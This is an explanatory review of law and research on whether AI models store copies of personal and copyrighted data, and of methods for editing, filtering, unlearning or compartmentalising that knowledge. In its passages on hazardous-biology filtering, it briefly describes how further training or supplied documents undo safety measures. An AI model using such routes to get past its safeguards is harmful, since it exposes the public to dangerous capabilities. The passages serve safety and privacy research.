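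Critics dispute the inference that a model stores whatever it can output. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that the court in the OpenAI case wrongly treated memorization as reproduction. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* objects that the judges relied on short fragments, such as a 25-word chorus, although memorization depends on interactions across the whole model.

The objection about length is fairly weak against the claim that the model memorized those words. Suppose a model that had never seen the song could guess each word correctly one time in four. It would get all 25 right about once in 4²⁵, or roughly 10¹⁵, attempts. A repetitive chorus would be easier to guess, but chance is still a poor explanation. The objection is stronger against the claim that a fragment proves the model contains the entire song.

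MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* describes the underlying choice as whether to judge a model by its behaviour or by its internal architecture. The Munich court judged by behaviour, while the London judge in the Getty case found that the weights had never contained a copy. Both Munich rulings come from a court of first instance, so higher courts could still reject them.

### Advocate General Szpunar's opinion

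The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the question in *Like Company v Google*, its first case on generative AI. A Hungarian publisher complains that Google's chatbot Gemini reused its news articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he regards the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained its models on these articles. He adds that EU law generally allows training on protected works under the exception for text and data mining.

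In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) discusses "the trained model in itself" while addressing these hypothetical questions. He warns that his views on such matters are sometimes provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. If the judges follow his advice and decline to answer the questions about training, their judgment will leave open whether a model contains copies of its training data. His opinion does not bind them, and Digital Policy Alert lists the case as still under deliberation.

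### How easy extraction has to be

Lemley and Cooper take a position between the Munich and London rulings. They predict that copyright law will treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if it is "straightforward to extract" that work. They accept that extraction is evidence of memorization, but under their test a memorized work would not count as a copy if extracting it took great effort. They call this outcome unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. American courts have not yet decided the question. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the disputes the article discusses, but was not working for any clients as of July 2026.

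The difficulty is to decide what counts as straightforward when the same prompt can produce different answers. In the Suno case, Conventus Law reports, GEMA repeated each identical prompt between 4 and 176 times. If a model reproduces a song with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A song that appears in 1% of outputs has about a 4% chance of appearing at least once in 4 attempts, and about an 83% chance in 176. A court would therefore probably find no copy if it allowed only a few attempts and probably find one if it allowed hundreds, even though the weights are the same.

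The GDPR also takes effort into account, but its threshold may be easier to reach. The EDPB expressly includes probabilistic extraction in its opinion, and its guidelines list cybercriminals and intelligence agencies among those who might try to identify someone. Software can repeat a prompt 176 times in minutes. Somebody could therefore be reasonably likely to use a method to find a person's address even if a copyright court considers that method too laborious.

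### From copyright to data protection

The Munich rulings lend support to the EDPB on a point shared by both areas of law, which is that a model can contain information even if it is spread across weights that nobody can read, and that outputs can be evidence of it. If higher courts uphold that finding, it will be harder to argue that weights contain no personal data simply because they are only numbers.

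The legal conclusions are harder to carry over. Copyright does not protect facts, and Szpunar advises that the press publishers' right at issue in *Like Company* does not either, but the GDPR covers facts about identifiable people. The Munich court also dismissed the only claim against OpenAI about harm to personality rights, which concerned attributing altered lyrics to the wrong person, not the GDPR.

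The difference is especially clear when the information is false. The Hungarian article in the Google case was about a singer, Kozsó, who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Gemini's summary added a special pool, with measurements, that the article never mentioned. This detail was not copied from the article, but under the GDPR a false statement about a named singer's plans can be personal data, and he may have a right to have it corrected.

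The GDPR also has no counterpart to the copyright exception for text and data mining, so a developer who may lawfully copy a web page for training still needs a separate legal basis for processing the personal data on it. Under *EDPS v SRB*, whether the same data is personal or anonymous can depend on who holds it, whereas whether a file contains a copy of a song does not.

Outputs often make it harder to prove that a model has stored a personal detail than that it has stored song lyrics. A model is very unlikely to produce 25 words of a song by chance, but one that has no information about a person's birthday will still guess the day and month correctly about once in 365 attempts. Across a million people, that would produce around 2,700 correct birthdays with none of them stored in the weights. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence of storage. The evidence is much stronger if the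 model keeps giving the correct date when users reword the question, especially if a model trained without that person's data fails to do so.

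## The view that stored information can be found and edited

GEMA won in Munich without showing which weights held its songs. Removing one song or one person's address from a model without retraining it is harder, because the developer must work out which weights to change. Some researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, think this is possible. They accept that storage is distributed, but argue that a fact's path through the network can be traced, and that a carefully calculated change to the weights can alter that fact while leaving most others unchanged.

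### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a method called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They mostly studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, which is very small by today's standards.

Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model continues with "Seattle". Causal tracing measures how much each internal state contributes to that answer. A state is the list of numbers that the network has computed for one token after one layer. The method involves three kinds of run:

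1. The researchers give the model the prompt and save every internal state.
2. They repeat the run, but add random noise to the numbers that stand for "The Space Needle" before these reach the first layer. The input no longer identifies the building clearly, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. They keep the noise but put one saved state back, for one token at one layer, and let the remaining calculations proceed. They do this for each token and layer in turn.

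The effect of a state is the amount of probability that its restoration brings back:

effect = P(Seattle, with noise and the state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, for the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Feed-forward layers accounted for most of this recovery. Restoring only their contribution brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. States at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, because the network produces its answer there.

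Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject as the network processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention then copies the result to the end of the prompt. This fits the idea that feed-forward layers act as a key-value memory.

However, a restored state also contains whatever the earlier layers have computed, so a strong effect does not prove that nearby weights hold the fact. Meng and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the test with the feed-forward outputs frozen at their noisy values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which suggests that the effect depends on the feed-forward layers after them. But these results are averages over many facts, and they do not identify the weights that hold any particular fact.

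### Rewriting one fact

Meng and colleagues then tried to change individual facts with a method they called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Suppose the goal is to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME changes one weight matrix, W, in a middle feed-forward layer. Multiplying W by a key k gives the value Wk. The method first computes two lists of numbers:

- k\*, the key for the Space Needle, which is an average over short random texts that end with its name
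- v\*, a value that leads the model to answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it, while changing the model's general description of the Space Needle as little as possible

It then replaces W with

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The first bracket is the gap between the desired value and the one the layer currently returns. The rest of the expression determines how much of this correction each input receives. For k\* the amount is 1, so the edited layer returns v\*. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse, C⁻¹, reduces the change in directions that many of those keys share. "Rank-one" means that the change is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row, though it can still alter every weight in the layer's weight matrix.

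The two-weight model shows why C matters. Changing only w₁ corrected Anna's house number but made Ben's answer wrong. If C includes both keys, C⁻¹k₁ is (1, −0.75), so ROME changes both weights and leaves Ben's answer at 3. ROME can fully preserve Ben's answer here because there are only two keys. A real layer receives far more keys than it has dimensions, so ROME can only keep the total change to the other keys' outputs small.

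Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements, editing GPT-2 XL to accept one at a time. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the question. It preferred the correct answer for 75.4% of questions about similar subjects that the edit should not affect, down slightly from 78.1% before the edit. When they used ordinary further training instead of ROME, the figure was 40.4%. In one example, they edited the model to place the physicist Pierre Curie in medicine. It then credited him with inventing the first vaccine, but still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy. Edits worked best in the middle layers, roughly where causal tracing had found the strongest effects, though later experiments have cast doubt on whether tracing shows where to edit.

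These scores are better evidence for correction than for deletion. An edit counts as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, so the old answer may still appear occasionally. The average gap between their probabilities was 97.9 percentage points for the original wording but only 62.7 for reworded questions. ROME also needs a new answer to replace the old one, so it is better suited to correcting errors about a person than to removing their information.

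Each edit also works in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". A developer who edited Anna's address would therefore need a second edit for questions about who lives there.

### Thousands of edits

MEMIT, the tool that Nolte and colleagues used on GPT-J, extends ROME to edit many facts at once. It spreads the change over several layers and balances errors on the new facts against errors on a sample of old ones. According to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), it can handle about 100 times as many edits as other methods.

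Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replace this balance with a stricter rule that an edit must have no effect on the old facts in the sample. They collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and look for directions that these keys hardly use. They then build a matrix P that removes everything from a proposed change Δ except the part in those free directions. Since ΔPK₀ = 0,

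(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the layer returns the same values for the sampled facts as before.

In the two-weight model, the weights can move only along the direction (0.8, −0.6) without changing the answer for Ben, whose key is (0.6, 0.8). Moving them 1.25 units in this direction changes them by (1, −0.75), which is the correction ROME found. If the model also had to keep a third person's answer unchanged, and that person's key pointed in a different direction from Ben's, no edit could correct Anna's answer without changing at least one of the other two.

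Fang and colleagues compared the methods by making 2,000 edits, one batch after another, to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights.

| | New answer preferred | New answer preferred, reworded question | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

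AlphaEdit did much better than the older methods, but accuracy on similar subjects still fell by more than 20 points. Its mathematical guarantee covers only the sampled facts, and only approximately, because the method treats a direction as free to edit if the keys for those facts have very small components along it. Few private individuals appear in a sample of Wikipedia facts, so edits could disturb the model's information about them without anyone noticing, unless the keys for that information happen to lie in the protected directions.

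Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the method's main results and then tested larger numbers of edits. Performance remained stable up to 3,000 edits but deteriorated after about 5,000. The method's advantage was inconsistent across newer model families, and large numbers of edits weakened both the models' general abilities and their tendency to refuse unsafe requests. The developer of a popular chatbot could easily receive more than 5,000 requests to correct or erase information.

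### Separating recitation from general ability

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) aimed to separate the parts of the weights that a model uses to recite memorized text from the parts it uses for general skills. They did not try to find individual facts.

The method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends upward as the weights move in a given direction, meaning a particular combination of changes to many weights. For a single memorized text, some directions have very high curvature, because a small change keeps the model from reciting the text correctly. But these directions differ from text to text, so their curvature is small when averaged over many texts. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text and 0 for 999 others, while a direction involved in grammar has a curvature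 of 1 for all 1,000. The averages are 0.1 and 1. Directions with low average curvature are therefore more likely to be the ones the model uses for recitation.

Merullo and colleagues applied this to two OLMo-2 language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, whose training data is public. They passed about 20 million tokens through each model and recorded the inputs to the feed-forward matrices and the returning error signals. They used these recordings to estimate the curvature with an approximation called K-FAC. They then split each matrix into components, kept enough of the most curved ones to account for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They edited only three layers of the larger model.

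Before the edit, the larger model recited the next 48 tokens of almost every test passage, because the researchers had chosen passages it had memorized. After the edit, it did this for only 3.4% of them. Exact recitation of famous quotations, which were not used to set up the method, fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. After a rival unlearning method that trained on examples of text to forget, the model still recited 60% of the quotations. A simpler edit that did not measure curvature did nearly as well as K-FAC on the larger model but clearly worse on the smaller one.

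The researchers also trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its pictures, so that it could learn those labels only by memorizing them. After the edit, it gave the memorized labels 3.5% of the time, down from 81.6%, and its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

The edit weakened some of the language model's useful abilities. The model kept nearly all of its performance on logical reasoning (95–106% of the original score) and on questions about a supplied document (93–99%), but only 74–86% on factual questions it had to answer from memory and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Factual accuracy fell most for rare kinds of fact. It fell by 78% relative to the original on questions about which person runs a company, but barely changed on questions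 about a country's largest city.

These results are good evidence that recitation and reasoning rely partly on different directions in the weights. But the method removes a kind of behaviour and has no forget set, the data an unlearning method must remove, so it cannot delete Anna's record while keeping Ben's. Merullo and colleagues also do not claim to have removed memories completely, and they expect memorized text to resurface after further training.

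### Neurons with one job

The case that information can be found in a model became stronger in late 2026, when several researchers argued that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field had assumed. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

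On this account, many of a neuron's seemingly unrelated functions grew out of one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what qualifies as one function. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him.

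Shone and Dunlap, in work for Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output, not only which inputs activate them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make it easier to follow a fact through the network. In related tests, neurons could detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the task, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models.

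Researchers often make sense of a model's activity by training a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, which re-describes a layer's activity as a longer list of features, few of them active at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the model's own neurons give an equally sparse description, so the separate network may not be needed. They used the neurons to trace which parts of a network cause a given behaviour.

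*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, measures how many neurons a model needs for each token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Across 23 open models, larger ones generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons. Even if each neuron is easy to understand on its own, tracing a prediction in a larger model would mean following more of them.

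### One job, many people

A neuron with one clear function, like the "John" neuron, can contribute to facts about different people, so it may be useless for deleting one person's data even if its function is perfectly understood. For example, a neuron that adds the word "Hamburg" to answers about birthplaces could affect answers about thousands of people.

Most people cannot have their own neuron. Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the "John" neuron, has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, and its training text almost certainly names many more people than that. A model can still tell people apart by combining neurons. If it represented each person with 5 neurons from a group of 100, there would be about 75 million possible combinations. With a million people spread evenly over these combinations, each neuron would help represent about 50,000 people. Switching off Anna's five neurons would affect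 the roughly 230,000 people who shared at least one of them.

Famous people may be an exception, as the Trump neuron suggests. In Cammarata's experiments with image models, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. If language models represent people similarly, a president may have a dedicated neuron while most private individuals share general ones. Deleting neurons to remove personal information would then work best for famous people, who are the least likely to have a right to deletion because the GDPR makes exceptions for information of public interest.

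Editing methods such as ROME avoid part of this problem because they change a direction that runs across many neurons. The edit does not require a neuron specific to Anna if her key differs enough from everyone else's. But ROME computes the key from the subject's name. Two women called Anna Müller would get the same key, so an edit meant for one would probably change the model's answers about the other.

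The loss of rare facts in the experiment by Merullo and colleagues is more encouraging, because it suggests that a model stores them in directions it uses for little else. If someone could find the directions that store one person's details, removing them might do limited damage. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) found in *LACUNA* that even a simple method could erase invented people's details well when given their exact location. They knew the location only because they had confined the details to chosen weights during training.

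## The view that control must come before or during training

Only to set up a test, Boglioni and colleagues chose in advance where the model would store the information, but some researchers think developers should do this routinely. On this view, nobody can reliably find a given piece of information in a finished model, so a developer must either keep it out of the training data or control where the model stores it during training.

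Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, give a reason to expect that searching for memorized text after training will often fail. They trained a small language model on 20,000 children's stories that each appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. In a second version, they attached a string of random tokens to each repeated story. They tried two ways of finding and switching off the neurons behind the memorized text. Both did more damage to the model's general ability when the target was an ordinary story than when it was a random string. A model probably recites an ordinary story with some of the same neurons it uses to write any story. For a simplified two-layer network, Ghosal and colleagues also prove that gradient descent does not reach the solution that separates memorization from general ability. Merullo and colleagues partly separated them in larger models,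 but the edited model lost some of its arithmetic ability and factual recall.

One drawback of acting in advance is that the developer must already know what to control. A company can decide before training that it does not want a model to know how to make a virus more dangerous, but it cannot predict which of the millions of people in its data will later ask to have their information erased.

### Filtering the training data

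O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the most direct method, which is to leave the unwanted text out. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and removed text about dangerous biology from the data for some of them. Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. Software kept every document with too few of these terms to raise suspicion, about 92% of the total.
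2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

For the main stage of training, the researchers removed every document the word list flagged, 8.4% of the total, without using the classifier. They used the classifier for one model in a shorter final stage. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

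The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. A model can beat chance on such tests without this knowledge, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-way questions. The researchers therefore also had the models evaluate each answer separately, without the alternatives. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

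Attempts to teach the missing knowledge back provide better evidence that it was absent. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about the withheld subjects, over 10,000 steps, and the models still showed substantial resistance to learning it. Safeguards that other researchers had added to models after training failed more than ten times sooner. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid those safeguards, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

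This protection is limited because anyone who can run 100 steps of training can probably run many thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining good training text is harder for an attacker than running more steps. The dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to make. Their models were also weak by the standards of the time, and a test of textbook facts is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

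Filters also remove useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the filter in *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, its precision is only 44%, so more than half of the documents it flags are harmless.

Personal data is harder to filter than dangerous biology because it has no distinctive vocabulary. Software can recognise an email address or a phone number by its form, but it is much less likely to detect that "the mayor's younger brother, who lost his licence after the crash on Mill Lane" identifies someone. Saha and Sinha (2025) report in *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* that even human annotators find it difficult to anonymise free text, because the task goes beyond spotting fixed categories such as names and places. Oualha (2025) adds in *SoK*, a survey of privacy technologies, that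 people can still be identified after their names and addresses are removed if someone matches the remaining details with another dataset. A filter that removed every mention of a person would avoid these problems, but the model would then learn no history or politics.

Deduplication removes repeated passages without anyone having to identify personal data. It works because repetition drives memorization. According to Saha and Sinha, a model's tendency to reproduce a passage grows more than proportionally with the number of copies. If two documents share a long enough passage, the software deletes it from one of them. But it compares wording, so it would leave in place a thousand differently worded statements of Lee Kuan Yew's address. Finding passages that are only approximately the same is harder.

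### Differential privacy

Differential privacy leaves the data in place, and its limit on the influence of any one record has an exact definition. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ in a single record, and M is a training procedure that involves some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of models that training might produce,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

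S could be the set of all models that give Anna's phone number when asked. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. If a model trained without Anna's record had a one-in-a-million chance of giving her number by luck, a model trained with it would have a chance of at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ, which developers make extremely small. If ε and δ were zero, training would produce the same distribution of models with or without Anna's record, which is the standard for exact unlearning. But the same would be true of every other record, so the model could learn nothing from its data.

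Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing each step of gradient descent. Normally the software combines the corrections from a batch of examples. In the private version, known as DP-SGD, it does the following:

1. It computes the gradient gᵢ, the list of numbers that determines how each weight should change, separately for every example i.
2. It shortens ("clips") any gradient longer than a fixed length C to exactly that length.
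3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise z to every entry. The noise has a typical size of σ × C.
4. It divides the total by the number of examples, L, and uses the result to adjust the weights.

As a formula, the private gradient is

g̃ = (1/L) × (clip(g₁) + clip(g₂) + … + clip(g_L) + z)

With C = 1 and σ = 0.6, suppose a model has two weights and Anna's record has the gradient (3, 4). This gradient has length 5, so the software shortens it to (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Noise of about 0.6 on each weight then largely hides whether her record was in the batch. A pattern that appears in a thousand records survives the noise, because their gradients point the same way and can add up to a length of 1,000 while the noise stays the same size.

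*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion weights that was trained with this method throughout its main training. They set σ to about 0.61, used batches of roughly 518,000 sequences and obtained a guarantee with ε of at most 2. To test for memorization, they gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly or almost exactly. They found no memorized text, whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had memorized some.

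The privacy protection made VaultGemma much less capable. The table compares it with a Gemma model of the same size and with GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

| | Easy science questions | Everyday situations | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | 51.8% | 39.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 71.3% | 61.0% | 39.8% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | 51.1% | 47.9% | 6.0% |

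Gemma 3 is a newer model with a different training recipe, so differential privacy may not account for the whole gap. The large loss on trivia still makes sense, because limiting the influence of each sequence suppresses facts that appear in only a few sequences, much as it suppresses private details.

The loss also affects accuracy, which the GDPR requires. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the same models by the share of their written statements that are true. On science topics, it reports an average of 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3.

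### Why protecting a sequence does not protect a person

VaultGemma's guarantee covers a "record" of 1,024 tokens, a little over a page of text. Google's researchers note that two copies of the same sequence count as separate records. Their sampling could include a document up to seven times, although for most sources the number was below three.

If a person's details occur in k records, the guarantee for all of them together weakens from ε to kε. For seven copies of one document, ε rises from 2 to 14. Since e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, the guarantee would allow an event with a one-in-a-million chance without the document to become certain with it. This is an upper bound on the risk, and real leakage may be far lower. But a person with a court case, a few forum profiles and some local news coverage could easily appear in more than seven sequences. The memorization test doesn't rule out leakage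 either, because it would miss an address that the model gave in a new sentence.

In principle, a developer could treat everything about one person as a single record. But the developer would then have to work out which of the billions of sequences concern each person, and a single news article may concern a dozen people. Saha and Sinha similarly observe that differential privacy works where private information has a clear border. Most web text has no such border, unlike customer accounts.

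Differential privacy is also poorly suited to controlling hazardous knowledge, because it is designed to preserve widely shared patterns, such as a technique that many textbooks and papers describe.

### Training in separable parts

Another approach lets the model learn the data but tracks which part learned what. The best-known early version is SISA (sharding, isolation, slicing and aggregation), a framework from 2021. As Oualha explains, the developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each, and combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. Each sub-model trains on its shard one slice at a time, and the developer saves the weights after each slice. To delete a record, the developer restores the last weights saved before the sub-model trained on that record's slice, then retrains from there without the record. The other sub-models never saw the record, so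 this achieves exact unlearning.

With 20 shards, deleting a document takes at most a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. The saving shrinks when one person appears in many documents. If 30 documents mention Anna and the developer assigned them to shards at random, they would be spread across about 16 of the 20 shards on average. Each sub-model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious handicap for a language model.

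*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, reduces that handicap by giving all the model's parts a common base. The researchers first trained a model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of public text. For each of seven further datasets, such as news, Reddit posts and computer code, they then copied the model's feed-forward layers and trained the copy, called an expert, on another 50 billion tokens. They kept the public model frozen, so each expert learned to work with it and, indirectly, with the other experts. In the finished model, a router chooses four of the eight experts for each token at each layer. To withdraw a dataset, its owner removes the expert trained on it and the router's entry for that expert.

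The full model averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. In a smaller comparison with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A model of the same general design trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on other tasks.

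FlexOlmo's deletion is convincing because the remaining weights were never trained on the withdrawn data. But it removes a whole dataset, which is impractical when one person in the news data asks for erasure. Retraining the news expert without the articles that mention that person would be more realistic, since it would take about a twentieth of the tokens used to train the public model. It would still fail if the public text contained the same details.

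People can still extract text from an expert while it is in use. Shi and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and had it generate ten continuations of each. The mathematics expert trained as a standalone model reproduced 1.6% of the documents nearly word for word, and FlexOlmo with that expert reproduced 0.7%. The public model, which was not trained on the mathematics data, reproduced 0.1%, apparently because some openings have only one likely continuation. The researchers advise owners of sensitive data to train their experts with differential privacy.

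### Steering data into chosen weights

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) control which weights a text can change by multiplying parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the text. A value of 1 lets that part of the gradient through and a value of 0 blocks it. If the developer blocks the gradient from text about viruses everywhere except in a few chosen neurons, the model has to learn about viruses in those neurons. Deleting them after training should remove the knowledge.

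Cloud and colleagues found that this method has an advantage over leaving out the labelled text when the labels are incomplete. In one experiment, they masked only the token "California" and steered it into a single position in the model's internal state. Related words they had not masked, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", became associated with the same position. They call this absorption. Once the chosen neurons are good at predicting text about a topic, they also help predict unlabelled text about it. This leaves smaller errors to correct, so the rest of the network learns less about the topic.

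They also tried the method on a model with 700 million weights, steering 20 words such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine" into chosen neurons. Deleting those neurons at first harmed the model more on general text than on text about dangerous biology. They then briefly retrained the model on general text and tried to restore its knowledge of biology with two documents. Afterwards, its loss was still 0.182 higher than before on biology, but only 0.032 higher on general text. So the method removed some knowledge specific to biology, but fell far short of separating it cleanly from the rest.

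Ghosal and colleagues identified two causes of this kind of damage in their own tests of masking. The general neurons don't learn anything useful from the masked text. They also come to depend on the chosen neurons, which are active throughout training, so deleting those neurons disrupts the rest.

Shilov and colleagues address the second problem by switching off the chosen weights during training on some of the ordinary text, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for biology. After they deleted these parts, the model knew less biology than models of the same general ability trained on filtered data. The filters had missed biology in articles on other subjects, and the reserved weights had absorbed much of it.

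Researchers measured absorption using stories in English and Spanish. They steered most of the Spanish text into reserved weights but left 144 million tokens of it unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model's Spanish was only as good as ordinary training on 965,000 tokens would have made it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Across models from 8 to 64 million weights, the larger ones leaked less.

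The method needed about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general ability, but the deletion was hard to undo. The Wikipedia model needed 92 million tokens of further training on biology to recover the deleted knowledge, as many as after the strictest filter. Recovery took only 13 million tokens after RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model.

These models are tiny compared with commercial ones, but *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea at a larger scale, in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. The study added separate modules for subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Switching a module off had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, and this remained true as the models grew. One training run can therefore serve both a hospital laboratory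 that needs virology and a public chatbot that should not have it, whereas filtering would require training two models.

Ghosal and colleagues propose a different method for memorized passages, which does not require anyone to choose a topic. All text trains a shared set of neurons, 70% of the total in their main experiment. The remaining neurons are "memorization sinks". Each passage has an identification number that determines which sinks are active when the model trains on it, so the same sinks are active every time the passage recurs. What many passages have in common builds up in the shared neurons. Between repetitions of a passage, other text tends to overwrite its exact wording in the shared neurons, but the wording lasts in the sinks because fewer passages change them. After training, the developer deletes all the sinks.

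In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, the method closed at least half of the gap in loss between passages the model had seen repeatedly and similar ones it had never seen, without harming general performance. Some memorization remained, and the researchers have not tested the method against determined attempts to extract the memorized text.

The sinks also depend on recognising repetitions. The method still worked when 10% of the repeated passages had wrong identification numbers, but much less well when 50% did. Two articles that give Anna's address in different words would have different numbers, so the address could build up in the shared neurons like any other general fact. Steering is therefore easiest for hazardous subjects, which developers can name in advance, and for repeated text, which software can match.

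### Effects on other people's data

Leaving one person's data out of training can expose someone else's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted real email addresses from the energy company Enron into Wikipedia text, each only once, and trained GPT-2 XL further on that text. At regular intervals they gave the model 25,000 random prompts and recorded which addresses it produced.

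The model output some email addresses only after further training on other text, not right after training on the addresses themselves. In some settings, this "assisted memorization" accounted for up to a third of the addresses the model output. The trigger was usually text with overlapping names. For example, if the model had already seen john.mccarthy@gmail.com, later text about other people called John or McCarthy could lead it to output that address. When the researchers removed such text and repeated the training, all but 10 of 177 affected addresses stopped appearing.

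Adding more people's addresses to the training data made the model reveal up to about 7.5 times as many of the addresses that were already there. Removing some people's addresses and retraining also made the model reveal others that it had not revealed before. Even exact unlearning of one person's data could therefore make someone else's address easier to extract, and a developer who checks only that the first person's data is gone would not notice.

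Most of the experiment's results came from a small, old model, and chance partly determines which addresses a model memorizes. Differential privacy would limit the effect, because its guarantee covers every possible outcome, including the release of someone else's address. But removing many records at once would weaken that limit, as repetition does.

### Facts the model never saw

A model may also infer information that its developer left out of the training data, as the guesses about Reddit users showed. For example, a model that has learned how a company forms its email addresses could produce an employee's correct address even if a filter had removed all of that employee's data.

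Cloud and colleagues raise the same problem for weapons. Much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so a filter broad enough to keep a model from inferring how to build one might make the model useless for biology. They think steering could remove a narrower set of abilities and leave the model more useful, but acknowledge that where a harmful ability and a useful one overlap, removing one may necessarily damage the other.

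Users can also supply the missing information themselves. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biology questions when given a summary of a research paper that contained the answer. A model that can search the web could find such a paper without help. Adding a safeguard to the finished model blocked most of these answers, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train a model without dangerous biology and let only trusted users connect it to a database of the withheld material.

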